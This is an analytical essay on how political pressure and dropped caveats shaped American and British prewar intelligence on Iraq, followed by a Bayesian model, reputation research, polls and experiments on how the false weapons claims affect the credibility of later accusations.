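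The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a resolution on 24 February declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. On the same day, France, Russia and Germany proposed tougher inspections. The sponsors amended their resolution on 7 March to give Iraq until 17 March to show full cooperation, hand over all its weapons and supply all information about any it had destroyed. Paul Kerr reported in *Coalition Forces Still Searching For WMD in Iraq* that France promised to veto any text that authorised force, Russia backed the French position, and compromise proposals with specific tasks and more time failed.

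A resolution needed nine votes and no veto. Bulgaria supported the three sponsors, and Syria was among the opponents. At least five of the six undecided members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) would have had to vote yes.

On 6 March, Bush said he would seek a vote whatever the likely result. Eleven days later his government abandoned the plan, and its UN ambassador, John Negroponte, blamed the French threat. Kerr reported that Washington had also failed to win a majority. Because no vote took place, the undecided members never had to say formally whether they doubted the evidence, opposed the war, or both. The United States maintained that it needed no further resolution, and Powell argued after the invasion began that the existing ones were sufficient.

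On 26 March, a week into the war, Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov said nobody would believe American or British claims to have found banned weapons unless international inspectors had assessed them. The Bush administration preferred to rely on its own search teams.

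## Whether politics shaped the intelligence

Politicisation means shaping intelligence judgments, or their public presentation, to suit a policy. Critics of the Iraq war have long accused the American and British governments of it, and defenders reply that official inquiries found none. The two sides often mean different things by the word.

### Four meanings of politicisation

People use the word "politicization" for at least four practices. Each leaves different kinds of evidence, so an inquiry that finds no sign of one can still find plenty of evidence of another.

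| Practice | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering a change | An official tells an analyst what to conclude | Drafts that changed after an instruction, or testimony from the analyst |
| Indirect pressure | Officials keep asking for the same paper until the doubts disappear | Judgments that hardened without new information, or analysts who kept doubts to themselves |
| Selective use | A minister cites the reports that support a charge and omits those that contradict it | Public statements compared with everything the speaker had received |
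| Removing caveats | "We judge that Iraq has" becomes "Iraq has" | Secret and public versions of the same judgment |

Indirect pressure is the hardest kind to prove because analysts may yield to it without noticing, and those who do notice have good reason not to admit it.

### What each inquiry could examine

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in two stages, in 2004 and 2008, and President Bush's WMD Commission reported in between. In Britain, Lord Butler, a retired head of the civil service (not UNSCOM's Richard Butler), led a review of the intelligence in 2004. Sir John Chilcot led the much longer Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016.

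| Inquiry | What it examined | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | The agencies' analysis and any pressure on analysts | Left most public statements by officials for later |
| Butler review, 2004 | British intelligence on weapons and how the government used it | Concentrated on systems, not on individuals |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | How the agencies reached their judgments | Had no authority to examine how policymakers used them |
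| Senate committee, 2008 | Whether officials' statements matched the intelligence | Did not judge why some did not |
| Iraq Inquiry, 2016 | British policy on Iraq from 2001 to 2009 | Did not rule on whether the war was legal |

The White House also refused to show the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence the president's daily intelligence briefs, though the WMD Commission saw some of them. Three Democratic senators complained in 2004 that the committee had put off "the central issue" of how officials had used the intelligence. The committee did not report on it until June 2008, after the 2004 presidential election and the 2006 congressional elections.

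### Pressure on the analysts

No inquiry found an order to change a judgment about Iraq's weapons. The Senate committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and followed up with five who supposedly knew of pressure on analysts. Two of the accounts concerned other countries. An under secretary of state had berated an analyst over the wording of a speech on Cuba, and a Pentagon official had told another analyst not to say "assassinated" in a briefing on Israel.

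Vice President Cheney visited the CIA about five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003. Analysts who briefed him said he listened and asked probing questions but did not push them towards an answer. In *Case Study*, the WMD Commission also found that no analyst had changed a judgment under political pressure. It considered hard questioning legitimate, even from officials who disliked what they were hearing.

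These findings are good evidence that nobody gave orders, but weaker evidence about indirect pressure, because both inquiries relied heavily on what analysts said about their own motives. Energy Department analysts denied any political pressure to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the commission also heard that the department "did not want to come out before the war and say" otherwise. An analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate committee that colleagues understood which assessments Pentagon civilians would not welcome, though he could not name a paper on Iraq that had changed as a result.

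The CIA also had a problem with conformity, which was not limited to Iraq. Analysts at its weapons centre told the WMD Commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of the centre's analysts said some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. Across the CIA's analysis directorate, the figure was 23 percent. After the invasion, two of the centre's analysts pressed for new assessments of Iraq's biological and chemical programmes, and both said the centre then told them to leave.

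Policymakers pushed hardest on whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, a separate question from its weapons. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA who reviewed its prewar work, reported that constant requests had created "significant pressure on the Intelligence Community to find evidence" of a connection. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who hears complaints of bias, told the Senate committee that the "hammering" was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

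Some of the push came from the CIA's own management. The head of analysis asked the analysts writing a June 2002 paper what they could come up with if they were to "stretch to the maximum the evidence". The paper did not satisfy the Pentagon's policy office, where a staff member advised superiors to ignore the CIA's interpretation. The office also prepared a rival briefing. Tenet agreed to delay the CIA's next paper so that Pentagon staff could discuss it with the analysts. The analysts made some changes but kept their conclusions, including that they had no credible information that Iraq knew of the September 11 attacks in advance. The Pentagon team still took its own briefing to White House officials.

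Analysts could resist heavy pressure when they had reasons to disagree, but most of them already believed what officials wanted to hear about chemical and biological weapons. Pressure on that subject would have been much harder to detect, because it only had to make doubts seem less worth raising, without reversing anyone's judgment.

The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported that the committee's Democrats and Republicans were unanimous except on whether politics had shaped the intelligence. The Democrats argued that it was "no coincidence" that the Estimate's errors "all broke in one direction". But a shared belief that Iraq was hiding weapons would also push errors in one direction, so the pattern does not show whether political pressure or that belief was responsible.

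### How the caveats vanished

The evidence about caveats is much clearer, because the texts survive. The CIA published a White Paper, a less cautious public version of the Estimate, on 4 October 2002, and the Senate committee compared the two. In these extracts, "CW" and "BW" stand for chemical and biological weapons.

| Secret Estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
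| "We have little specific information" on the CW stockpile, which is "probably" at least 100 tonnes and "possibly as much as 500" | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agent" |
| "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", with possible targets "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

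In the first pair, the White Paper presented the analysts' opinion about how much they were missing as a fact about what Iraq was doing. Its readers could not tell that analysts had partly inferred the hidden weapons from their own failure to see them. The chemical sentence kept "probably" but left out the admission that the agencies knew little.

The changes made some claims more certain and others less certain. The White Paper stated without qualification that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents, but it added "probably" before listing them.

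The White House requested the White Paper in May 2002, through a committee of senior National Security Council officials, four months before senators asked for the Estimate. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados pointed to a draft from July, before the Estimate it supposedly summarised existed. Once work on the Estimate began, staff adapted its main conclusions for the public White Paper.

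Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, was in charge of the White Paper. He told the Senate committee that he had asked the drafters to avoid "we" purely for style, because he did not know whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name. But a 1998 White Paper on the same subject had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

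Officials also said they had not named the agencies that disagreed about the aluminium tubes because Iraq might learn which cover story Americans would find believable. This was a poor reason, because the White Paper already reported that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Leaving out the names only kept readers from learning that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. Nobody explained to the committee why the words about the American homeland were added.

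Carelessness explains some of the differences between the two papers. The WMD Commission blamed an awkward attempt to make them match. CIA analysts also told the Senate committee that even the secret Estimate should have put "we assess" or "we judge" before its statement that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". Still, officials had commissioned the White Paper for a public debate about war, and most of the changes strengthened their side. Pillar later said that the paper was meant to strengthen the public case for war, and that he regretted his part in it.

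### What officials told the public

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials* (2008) covered five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell, and other statements. Rockefeller (2008), the committee's Democratic chairman, presented the findings to the Senate in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*. He said many of the statements had matched the intelligence, although the intelligence was wrong, but that officials had often spoken with more certainty than the agencies and had left out dissents.

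Other statements lacked support in the intelligence. It did not substantiate the claim that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, and it contradicted the claim that Saddam was prepared to give terrorists weapons for attacks on the United States. It also did not support Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's statement that Iraq had weapons facilities too deep underground for conventional air strikes to destroy.

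Some of the firmest claims came before the agencies had finished their Estimate. Cheney said on 26 August 2002, "we know that Saddam has resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons". On 26 September, Rumsfeld said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and active programmes, and that "there isn't any debate about it". Five days later, the intelligence chiefs approved an Estimate in which the agencies disagreed about the nuclear programme.

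Officials also controlled which secrets became public. Rockefeller pointed out that the administration could declassify whatever helped its case, while anyone who disclosed the rest risked prosecution. The White Paper, for example, omitted the judgment that Iraq was unlikely to start a chemical or biological attack unless Saddam feared for his regime. An intelligence officer told the Senate committee that the agencies had low confidence in this judgment and did not want to reveal to Saddam their view of his thinking. The CIA released the judgment after senators asked.

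A speaker could also mislead without saying anything false. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in its 2004 study that officials routinely treated nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a single "WMD" threat. This grouped chemical weapons, which Iraq seemed likely to have, with nuclear weapons, for which there was no evidence.

The committee approved the 2008 report by ten votes to five. According to the Inter Press Service, two Republicans, Olympia Snowe and Chuck Hagel, joined the majority. Four of the other Republicans objected that the Democrats had refused to review similar statements by the Clinton administration and had not let the officials concerned respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* quotes their conclusion that the report was "a waste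 of committee time and resources".

The complaint about the right to respond was reasonable, since the speakers might have known of intelligence that the committee had missed. Democrats' earlier statements show that many politicians believed Iraq was armed, but they do not provide evidence for an unsupported claim about al-Qaeda. Rockefeller defended leaving out members of Congress by saying that they saw less intelligence and were not the ones pushing for an invasion. The committee did not decide why officials had gone beyond the intelligence, so it did not find that they lied.

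The British inquiries reached similar conclusions about the dossier that Blair's government published in September 2002. Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he wrote that readers may have thought there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" behind the dossier than there was. Cirincione and Alexis (2004), in *A Job Half Done*, called this one of his report's "great understatements". Butler also criticised the dossier for claiming that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes without explaining which weapons it meant.

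Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but he found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. He also found that Britain's intelligence chiefs should have made clear to Blair that they had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still making weapons.

### Would the agencies have been wrong anyway?

Pillar left government in 2005 and argued the next year in *Foreign Affairs* that the administration had used intelligence to justify a war it had already chosen. He wrote that analysts knew which answers were welcome and could bend towards them without realising it. In his view, asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them would reveal only the crudest interference.

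In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner argued that leaders who publicly commit themselves to a disputed policy want their intelligence agencies to appear to agree with them. He thought this explained why American and British judgments became firmer in 2002, as both governments tried to win support for confronting Iraq.

Robert Jervis, who thought the agencies' mistake understandable, doubted that politics had caused much of it. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war, including France and Germany, also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. The American agencies had resisted pressure to link Iraq to al-Qaeda, the issue on which they were pressed hardest, and the Estimate included their dissents on the aluminum tubes. But Jervis accepted that the political atmosphere had discouraged the agencies from reconsidering their conclusions and encouraged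 too much certainty.

His argument from foreign services is good but weaker than it looks. The WMD Commission found that Western services had shared reports, and even analysis, without revealing their sources, so several services could repeat one informant's story and seem to confirm each other. Even so, a government opposed to the war had no policy reason to believe such reports. Its belief suggests that analysts did not need pressure from Washington to think Iraq was armed, though it does not explain why the Americans became so certain.

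The case for political influence relies heavily on how quickly American judgments changed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace listed five signs of pressure during 2002: Cheney's visits, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the speed with which the Estimate was produced, its many dissents, and the Pentagon's separate analysis. It said the change in judgments suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

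Two of these signs are weak. The rush is poor evidence of White House pressure, because senators had made the request. Open dissents also suggest that some agencies felt free to disagree. Part of the change came before 2002, in the judgments on biological weapons that relied on Curveball.

The estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile rose in 2002, and some analysts at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center disagreed with the increase. They thought Iraq still had no more than 100 tonnes, and two of them told the WMD Commission that the drafters had deliberately left out their view. The commission rejected this charge. The center had several chances to dissent but asked only for milder wording, such as "up to" 500 tonnes instead of "as much as". Its analysts may have held back because of the atmosphere or because their disagreement was small, and the record does not show which.

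*Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?*, a historical study of American policy on Iraq's nuclear programme, traces the political influence back to 1991. It argues that American leaders needed a new enemy to justify military spending after the Cold War, and Iraq became the leading "rogue state". The CIA then never seriously considered that nuclear inspectors might have succeeded. This explanation fits the nuclear programme fairly well but is less convincing for biological weapons, because Iraq was still lying about those in 1995, which gave analysts a legitimate reason for suspicion.

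Political influence is most plausible in early 2003, when the agencies hardly changed their views despite the inspectors' new findings. Butler noted that the British government had not re-evaluated its intelligence either. Ordinary stubbornness could explain this, but by then troops were gathering for an invasion, and an analyst who changed his mind would have undermined the invasion.

Jervis is probably right that the agencies would have believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction even without political pressure. Pillar and Rovner better explain why that belief sounded so certain in public, and perhaps why nobody reopened the question before the war.

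### What the answer means for later accusations

If the intelligence failure on Iraq was an honest mistake, better methods should make later American accusations more believable. A foreign government could give an accusation more weight if it found that analysts had checked their sources and considered other explanations, as the newer standards require.

Better analysis helps much less if officials remove the analysts' caveats afterwards. The Democrats on the Senate committee warned in 2004 that laws to improve collection and analysis would be "powerless" to stop officials from slanting the results. A listener who fears this should discount an accusation that suits the accuser's policy. The discount should be larger the more often the accuser would make such an accusation if it were false. An inconvenient finding deserves more trust. For example, the CIA's refusal to link Iraq to the September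 11 attacks was more believable because senior officials had wanted the opposite answer.

Both concerns apply to Iraq, but outsiders can rarely tell which one matters more during a dispute. Someone who read the White Paper in October 2002 could not tell that it left out the Estimate's phrase "we judge", because the Estimate's wording was still secret. A government that wants others to believe its next accusation could publish the dissents and the analysts' level of confidence with it.

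## How one false accusation changes belief in the next

A government that hears an accusation has to judge the accuser's false-alarm rate, which is how likely the accuser would have been to make the accusation if it were false. After Iraq, other governments had reason to think the American rate was higher than they had supposed. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to calculate how much less to believe the next accusation.

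### Bayes' rule for a single accusation

The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 percent chance gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

odds after the accusation = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of an accusation if there is a violation ÷ chance of an accusation if there is none

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A state has declared its weapons, and a listening government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the declaration is incomplete, meaning the state still holds some it left out. An accuser speaks up in 80 percent of cases where a declaration is incomplete and in 10 percent of cases where it is complete. After an accusation, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, so the odds that the declaration is incomplete rise from 0.25 to 2. The listener should now think there is about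 a 67 percent chance that it is incomplete.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such declarations, 20 would be incomplete, and the accuser would denounce 16 of them. It would also denounce 8 of the 80 complete ones, so 16 of its 24 accusations would be right.

False alarms matter a lot here because most declarations are complete. If the accuser caught every real violation rather than 80 percent, belief after an accusation would rise only from 67 to 71 percent. If it instead halved its false-alarm rate to 5 percent, belief would rise to 80 percent.

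### What a listener learns from one error

Governments don't know each other's false-alarm rates, so they have to estimate them from experience. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to describe such an estimate, and its mean is a/(a + b). Here, a is roughly the number of false alarms the listener remembers, and b is the number of times the accuser kept quiet about a state that was complying. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 1/10, the same as the 10 percent in the example.

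One new false alarm changes Beta(1, 9) to Beta(2, 9), with a mean of 2/11, or about 18 percent. The likelihood ratio drops from 8 to 4.4, and belief after the next accusation drops from 67 to 52 percent. A government that wanted to be 60 percent sure in order to support sanctions would have supported them before the error but not after it.

The error lowers belief this much only because the listener had so little experience. Beta(10, 90) also has a mean of 10 percent, but it represents about a hundred past cases, and one more false alarm would lower belief only to 65 percent. A small number of past cases is probably more realistic for accusations about hidden weapons, because outsiders seldom find out for certain whether such an accusation was right. They did in Iraq largely because an army had occupied the country.

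It is also unclear how many false alarms Iraq should count as. The United States was wrong about chemical stocks, biological stocks, mobile laboratories and a revived nuclear programme, but these errors were connected, and Curveball's story contributed to three of them. Counting them as four separate errors would be too harsh. It would put the false-alarm rate at 5/14 and leave a listener only 36 percent sure of a violation after the next accusation. The United States was right, however, that Iraq's declaration was incomplete about old anthrax production, so Iraq counts as a false alarm only about what it still held.

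A listener may also decide that the accuser spoke for policy reasons rather than making an honest mistake. This is a bigger change than counting one more error, because it affects how the listener judges every accusation from the same source. If the listener now puts the false-alarm rate at 40 percent, the likelihood ratio is 2 and belief after an accusation is 33 percent.

| Listener's view of the accuser | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an accusation |
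|---|---|---|---|
| No known errors of this kind | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| One honest false alarm | 18% | 4.4 | 52% |
| Four separate false alarms | 36% | 2.2 | 36% |
| Speaks for policy reasons | 40% | 2 | 33% |

Even the most suspicious listener in the table should raise its estimate of the probability of a violation from 20 percent to 33 percent after hearing the accusation. An accusation would carry no information only if the accuser were just as likely to make it against a compliant state as against a violator. A government that dismissed the charge by citing Iraq would be ignoring a one-in-three chance that it was true.

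Trust recovers slowly in this model. After one false alarm, the accuser would have to stay silent about nine more states that proved to be complying before the estimated false-alarm rate fell back to 10 percent. A correct accusation would make the listener think the accuser is better at catching cheats, but it would not lower the estimated false-alarm rate, because it concerns a state that was cheating.

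Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, use a simpler version in which each listener has one estimate of how often a source is right. If π is the listener's starting belief, and the source has been right α times and wrong β times, then:

belief after an accusation = πα / (πα + (1 − π)β)

With a starting belief of 20 percent and a source that has been right nine times and wrong once, a new accusation raises the belief to 69 percent. If the source has made one more error, the belief rises only to 53 percent, almost the same as in the example above. In this version, a correct accusation does restore some trust. But a single accuracy figure cannot describe an accuser that would denounce its rival regardless of the facts, because such an accuser never misses a violation and raises a false alarm whenever the rival complies.

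Chaudoin and Lim also leave out what people might learn from an accuser's silence. They compare these people to newspaper readers, who do not often think about the articles a paper chose not to write. If they are right, the nine cases of silence needed to repair the accuser's record would mostly go unnoticed.

### Confirmation by an independent inspector

An accuser that few people trust can still persuade them if someone else confirms the charge. Suppose an inspector reports a violation, and such a report is eight times as likely when the violation is real as when it is not. For the listener who thought the accuser spoke for policy reasons, the report raises the odds of a violation from 0.5 to 4, and belief from 33 to 80 percent, which is more than a trusted accuser could achieve alone.

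Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, if the accused is complying, the inspector is no more likely to err when the accuser has erred. This assumption can fail if the inspector relies on the accuser's documents, if both heard the same informant, or if they share a mistaken belief, as UNMOVIC and Washington did about Iraq's missing anthrax.

Suppose the inspector confirms 80 percent of real violations and normally has a 10 percent false-alarm rate, but confirms half of the accuser's false accusations because they share a source. The confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and belief in the accusation rises only from 33 to 44 percent. If the inspector merely repeats the accuser, belief stays at 33 percent. The Western intelligence services that passed one another reports on Iraq were not independent of one another either.

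An inspector's failure to find a violation is also evidence. At the normal rates in this example, an independent inspector would miss a real violation 20 percent of the time and, when there is no violation, correctly report nothing 90 percent of the time. A report of no violation would lower the suspicious listener's belief in the accusation from 33 to 10 percent, and that of a listener who had trusted the accuser from 67 to 31 percent. The second listener would still be far from certain that the accused is innocent, but the drop should be enough to make the accuser reconsider.

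### Do governments judge by past conduct?

These calculations assume that governments remember an accuser's record and use it. Political scientists disagree about whether governments do this, although most of their research is about threats rather than accusations.

Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) models diplomacy as a repeated game of "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty. In this model, a state could often gain something today by bluffing, but if others catch it, they will be slower to believe it for some time, and it will find it harder to get what it wants. The fear of losing a reputation for honesty gives states a reason to tell the truth, so even cheap talk can convey information.

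Daryl Press and Jonathan Mercer doubt that past conduct matters this much. Press studied European politics in the 1930s and American and Soviet behaviour in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do. They looked at its present power and what it had at stake. Mercer drew on psychology to argue that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances of that crisis but its firmness to its character, so a state can gain a reputation for firmness but not for weakness.

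*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that these critics were wrong to look for evidence of reputation in discussions held during crises. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used an opponent's record to judge what it cares about, and they then discuss newer information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight for a colonial possession. A historian who read only the discussions held after the invasion would find no direct evidence of that reasoning.

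Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested this with data on 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state's reputation as damaged if the state yielded without using force, and they assumed the damage faded to nothing over ten years. After controlling for how many disputes a state had been in, they found that a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as a state that had not yielded for a decade. The link held when they compared each pair of countries only with its own history, so lasting differences between countries do not explain it.

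The effect was weaker among countries that had only watched, which were about 60 percent more likely to challenge a state that had recently yielded to another country. Yielding over territory made a new challenge over territory more than fifteen times as likely, but yielding over something else had no clear effect on territorial challenges. A change of leader did not eliminate the effect.

Supporters and critics of the reputation argument disagree less than they first appear to. In an exchange in War on the Rocks, one critic accepted that a state's past behaviour probably influences potential adversaries, but rejected the stronger claim that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. The statistics do not support the stronger claim either, because they show that the effect of past behaviour fades as disputes become less alike.

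### From threats to claims of fact

The research on threats applies only partly to accusations. A threat is about what the speaker will do, so a speaker who makes an empty one is bluffing. But an honest accuser can be wrong about what somebody else has done, so listeners have to judge the accuser's competence as well as its honesty.

Sartori's theory covers only honesty. If American leaders sincerely believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, they were not bluffing on that point, and under her theory other states have no reason to punish them for it. A listener using Bayes' rule would still trust them less, because an honest accuser with poor sources also raises false alarms. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo noted in War on the Rocks that other researchers have found evidence of reputations for honesty, and that states which keep their alliance commitments get better terms from later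 allies. But keeping a promise is more like carrying out a threat than like judging another state's weapons correctly.

If Press's view of threats also applied to accusations, a listener would set Iraq aside and ask what the accuser can see now and what it would gain from being believed. The listener can often tell what the accuser would gain, but it is hard to know what the accuser can see because the accuser keeps its sources secret. A state threatened with war can at least count its opponent's ships and troops. A listener has no such way to check another government's informants, so it has to rely more on that government's past accuracy. The past therefore probably matters more for accusations based on secret intelligence than for threats.

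The territorial result suggests that the false accusation against Iraq should most damage the credibility of similar accusations, such as a charge of hidden weapons that rests on secret sources and comes before a war. It should do less damage to a claim that outsiders can check, for example in commercial satellite photographs. This extends Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument, since they did not study accusations. Their data also cannot settle how long the Iraq accusation should count against the United States, because they assumed that past conduct stops mattering after ten years, and the accusation is more than twice that old.

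### What polls found

Pollsters began measuring the damage to government credibility early. For *A Year After Iraq War* (2004), Pew Research Center asked people in nine countries why American and British leaders had claimed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Respondents could answer that the leaders had mostly "lied to provide a reason for invading Iraq" or "were themselves misinformed by bad intelligence". The interviews began on 19 February 2004, a month after David Kay left the search for the weapons.

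| Country | People interviewed | Said leaders mostly lied |
|---|---|---|
| France | 504 | 82% |
| Germany | 500 | 69% |
| Jordan | 1,000 | 69% |
| Turkey | 1,017 | 66% |
| Russia | 1,002 | 61% |
| Pakistan | 1,242 | 61% |
| Morocco | 1,000 | 48% |
| Britain | 500 | 41% |
| United States | 1,000 | 31% |

The margin of error was about 5 points in the three countries with samples of around 500 and 3.5 points in the others. The Moroccan sample was entirely urban, and the Pakistani sample was mostly urban.

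The two answers correspond roughly to two rows of the earlier table. People who think leaders were misinformed have seen one honest false alarm, while those who think leaders lied have reason to distrust everything those leaders say on the subject. In six of the nine countries, solid majorities thought leaders had lied.

Pew Research Center then asked respondents who said the leaders had lied whether those leaders had known that Iraq had no weapons or had chosen to believe only the intelligence that helped their case. Half of all French respondents thought the leaders had known, as did 44 percent in Turkey and 9 percent in the United States. No official inquiry reached that conclusion, so many people abroad judged Washington and London more severely than the inquiries did.

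At least half of respondents in each of the eight countries surveyed outside the United States said the war had made them less confident that America was trustworthy. The figure was 82 percent in Germany, 78 percent in France and 58 percent in Britain. But the question was about the war as a whole, and people had many reasons to object to it besides the false weapons claims.

Earlier polls suggest that the war itself did much of the harm. In Germany, favourable opinion of the United States fell from 61 percent in the summer of 2002 to 25 percent in March 2003, and in France it fell from 63 to 31 percent. Both drops came before American search teams had failed to find weapons stocks. Opinion in both countries recovered somewhat by May and then slipped again. The missing weapons are a more plausible explanation for the drop in Britain, where favourable opinion fell from 70 to 58 percent between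 May 2003 and March 2004, while the searches were failing. But there was other bad news from Iraq in those months, so the drop only suggests that the missing weapons did harm.

*Iraq WMD failures shadow US intelligence 20 years later*, a 2023 Associated Press article by Nomaan Merchant, reported an AP-NORC poll in which only 18 percent of American adults had a great deal of confidence in the government's intelligence agencies. This was probably the poll described in AP-NORC (2023), which interviewed 1,081 adults from 16 to 20 March 2023 and had a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Merchant linked the result to Iraq, but a single figure from 2023 cannot show how much the Iraq failure reduced confidence. People who chose a milder answer than "a great deal" might also still believe most of what the agencies report.

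More in Common's *Operation Iraqi Freedom at 20* (2023) found that 60 percent of 2,000 American adults polled in early 2023 felt that political leaders had lied to justify the Iraq war. This is almost double the American figure from 2004, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier question offered bad intelligence as an alternative explanation. In another American poll from early 2023, reported in Axios' *20 years on, most Americans say Iraq invasion was the wrong decision* (2023), 36 percent of 1,018 adults thought the United States had been right to invade. The share was 58 percent among Republicans and 26 percent among Democrats.

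Party loyalty makes American polls a poor guide to what people think of the intelligence agencies' accuracy. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reported that between surveys in 2020 and 2021, as Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump as president, Democrats became more likely to call the agencies vital and Republicans less likely. Lawfare's *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* described the same pattern. In 2024, 15 percent of people who disapproved of Biden called the agencies a threat to civil liberties, compared with 6 percent of those who approved. The researchers planned another survey for the summer of 2025, when Trump was back in office and the agencies had new leaders.

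None of these polls measures what governments believe. A government may have its own satellites and spies, can ask Washington for evidence in private, and has to consider trade and alliances when deciding what to say. Diplomats' opinions are more relevant but harder to count. Richard Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told The National (2023) that the episode did "enormous damage to US credibility at the UN" and that the effects still lingered. He also criticised the decision to fight without the Council's explicit authority, so his judgment, like the polls, does not separate the effect of the false claims from that of the war.

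### What experiments found

Experiments can separate causes better because researchers decide what each person reads. In October 2024, Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries that don't consistently side with either the West or its rivals. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and another read that the International Criminal Court (ICC) had. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

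People who read the American accusation thought Russian guilt slightly less likely than people who read no accusation. The court's accusation had almost no effect on average. In all four countries, respondents trusted the court more than they trusted the United States, by 5 points in India and 18 in Turkey.

The effects varied with people's trust in the accuser and their prior beliefs about Russia's guilt. Among people who distrusted the United States, its accusation lowered belief in Russian guilt by 4.4 points for those who had already thought Russia probably guilty and by 3.2 points for those who had not. The first group also became less willing to support sanctions. People who trusted the United States hardly changed their views. The court's accusation raised belief in Russian guilt by about 3 points among people who trusted the court and had doubted Russia's guilt, though this result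 was only marginally significant.

The experiment also measured trust in the accusers. Reading about the American accusation lowered trust in the United States as a source by about 1.5 points out of 100, while reading about the court's accusation raised trust in the court. Chaudoin and Lim see a feedback loop in which an accuser that people already distrust can lose more credibility with each new accusation. They suggest that the United States would persuade more people by working through international organisations.

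The American results fit Bayes' rule less well than the court's do. An accusation should lower people's belief in the accused's guilt only if they think the accuser is more likely to accuse the innocent than the guilty, and few people can have thought quite that about the United States. Some respondents may have been expressing annoyance at the United States. People who trusted the United States should also have become more convinced, but they did not. The effects were also small, and respondents had probably already heard about the war crimes in the accusation.

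Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, ran another set of experiments on replies that accuse the critic of similar faults. They surveyed 2,452 American adults in 2021 and another 3,200 in 2022. In one invented story, American intelligence discovered that a foreign government had secretly given $60 million to a candidate in a French presidential election. The accused government then declined to comment, denied the charge or pointed to something the United States had done.

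Pointing to American misdeeds reduced support for US criticism of another country and for punishing that country. It worked better when the American misdeed was recent and similar to the one being criticized, and about as well for Russia as for Germany. Replies from American officials often failed to undo the effect. When the accusation is of hidden weapons, Iraq is a very similar case but an old one, so these results do not clearly predict how well citing it would work.

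Secret information can also win support without anyone checking it. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments to study how people respond when unnamed officials selectively reveal foreign-policy secrets. It argues that such disclosures can increase public support for using force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. A government whose poll numbers rose after a leak could easily conclude that the public believed its factual claims, when the leak had only reassured people about the policy.

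None of these experiments reminded people of Iraq's missing weapons before showing them a new accusation. A direct test would remind a randomly chosen half of the participants, then compare how far the two halves believed a new claim about another country. Reminding a third group of the war without mentioning the weapons would help separate the effect of the false claim from that of the invasion.

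### Sincere doubt and convenient doubt

A government can cite Iraq because it doubts an accusation or because doing so helps a friendly state, embarrasses Washington or avoids a damaging decision. It may well have both kinds of reason, and it will say much the same thing whatever its motives.

Citing Iraq is also a better reply to an accusation than most "you did it too" arguments, because the Iraq failure affects the estimate of the false-alarm rate and so bears on whether the new charge is true. If a country accused of meddling in an election points out that the United States has done the same, it may show that Washington is a hypocrite, but it gives no reason to think the charge is false. Iraq should lower a listener's trust only once, though, because repeating the example adds no new information.

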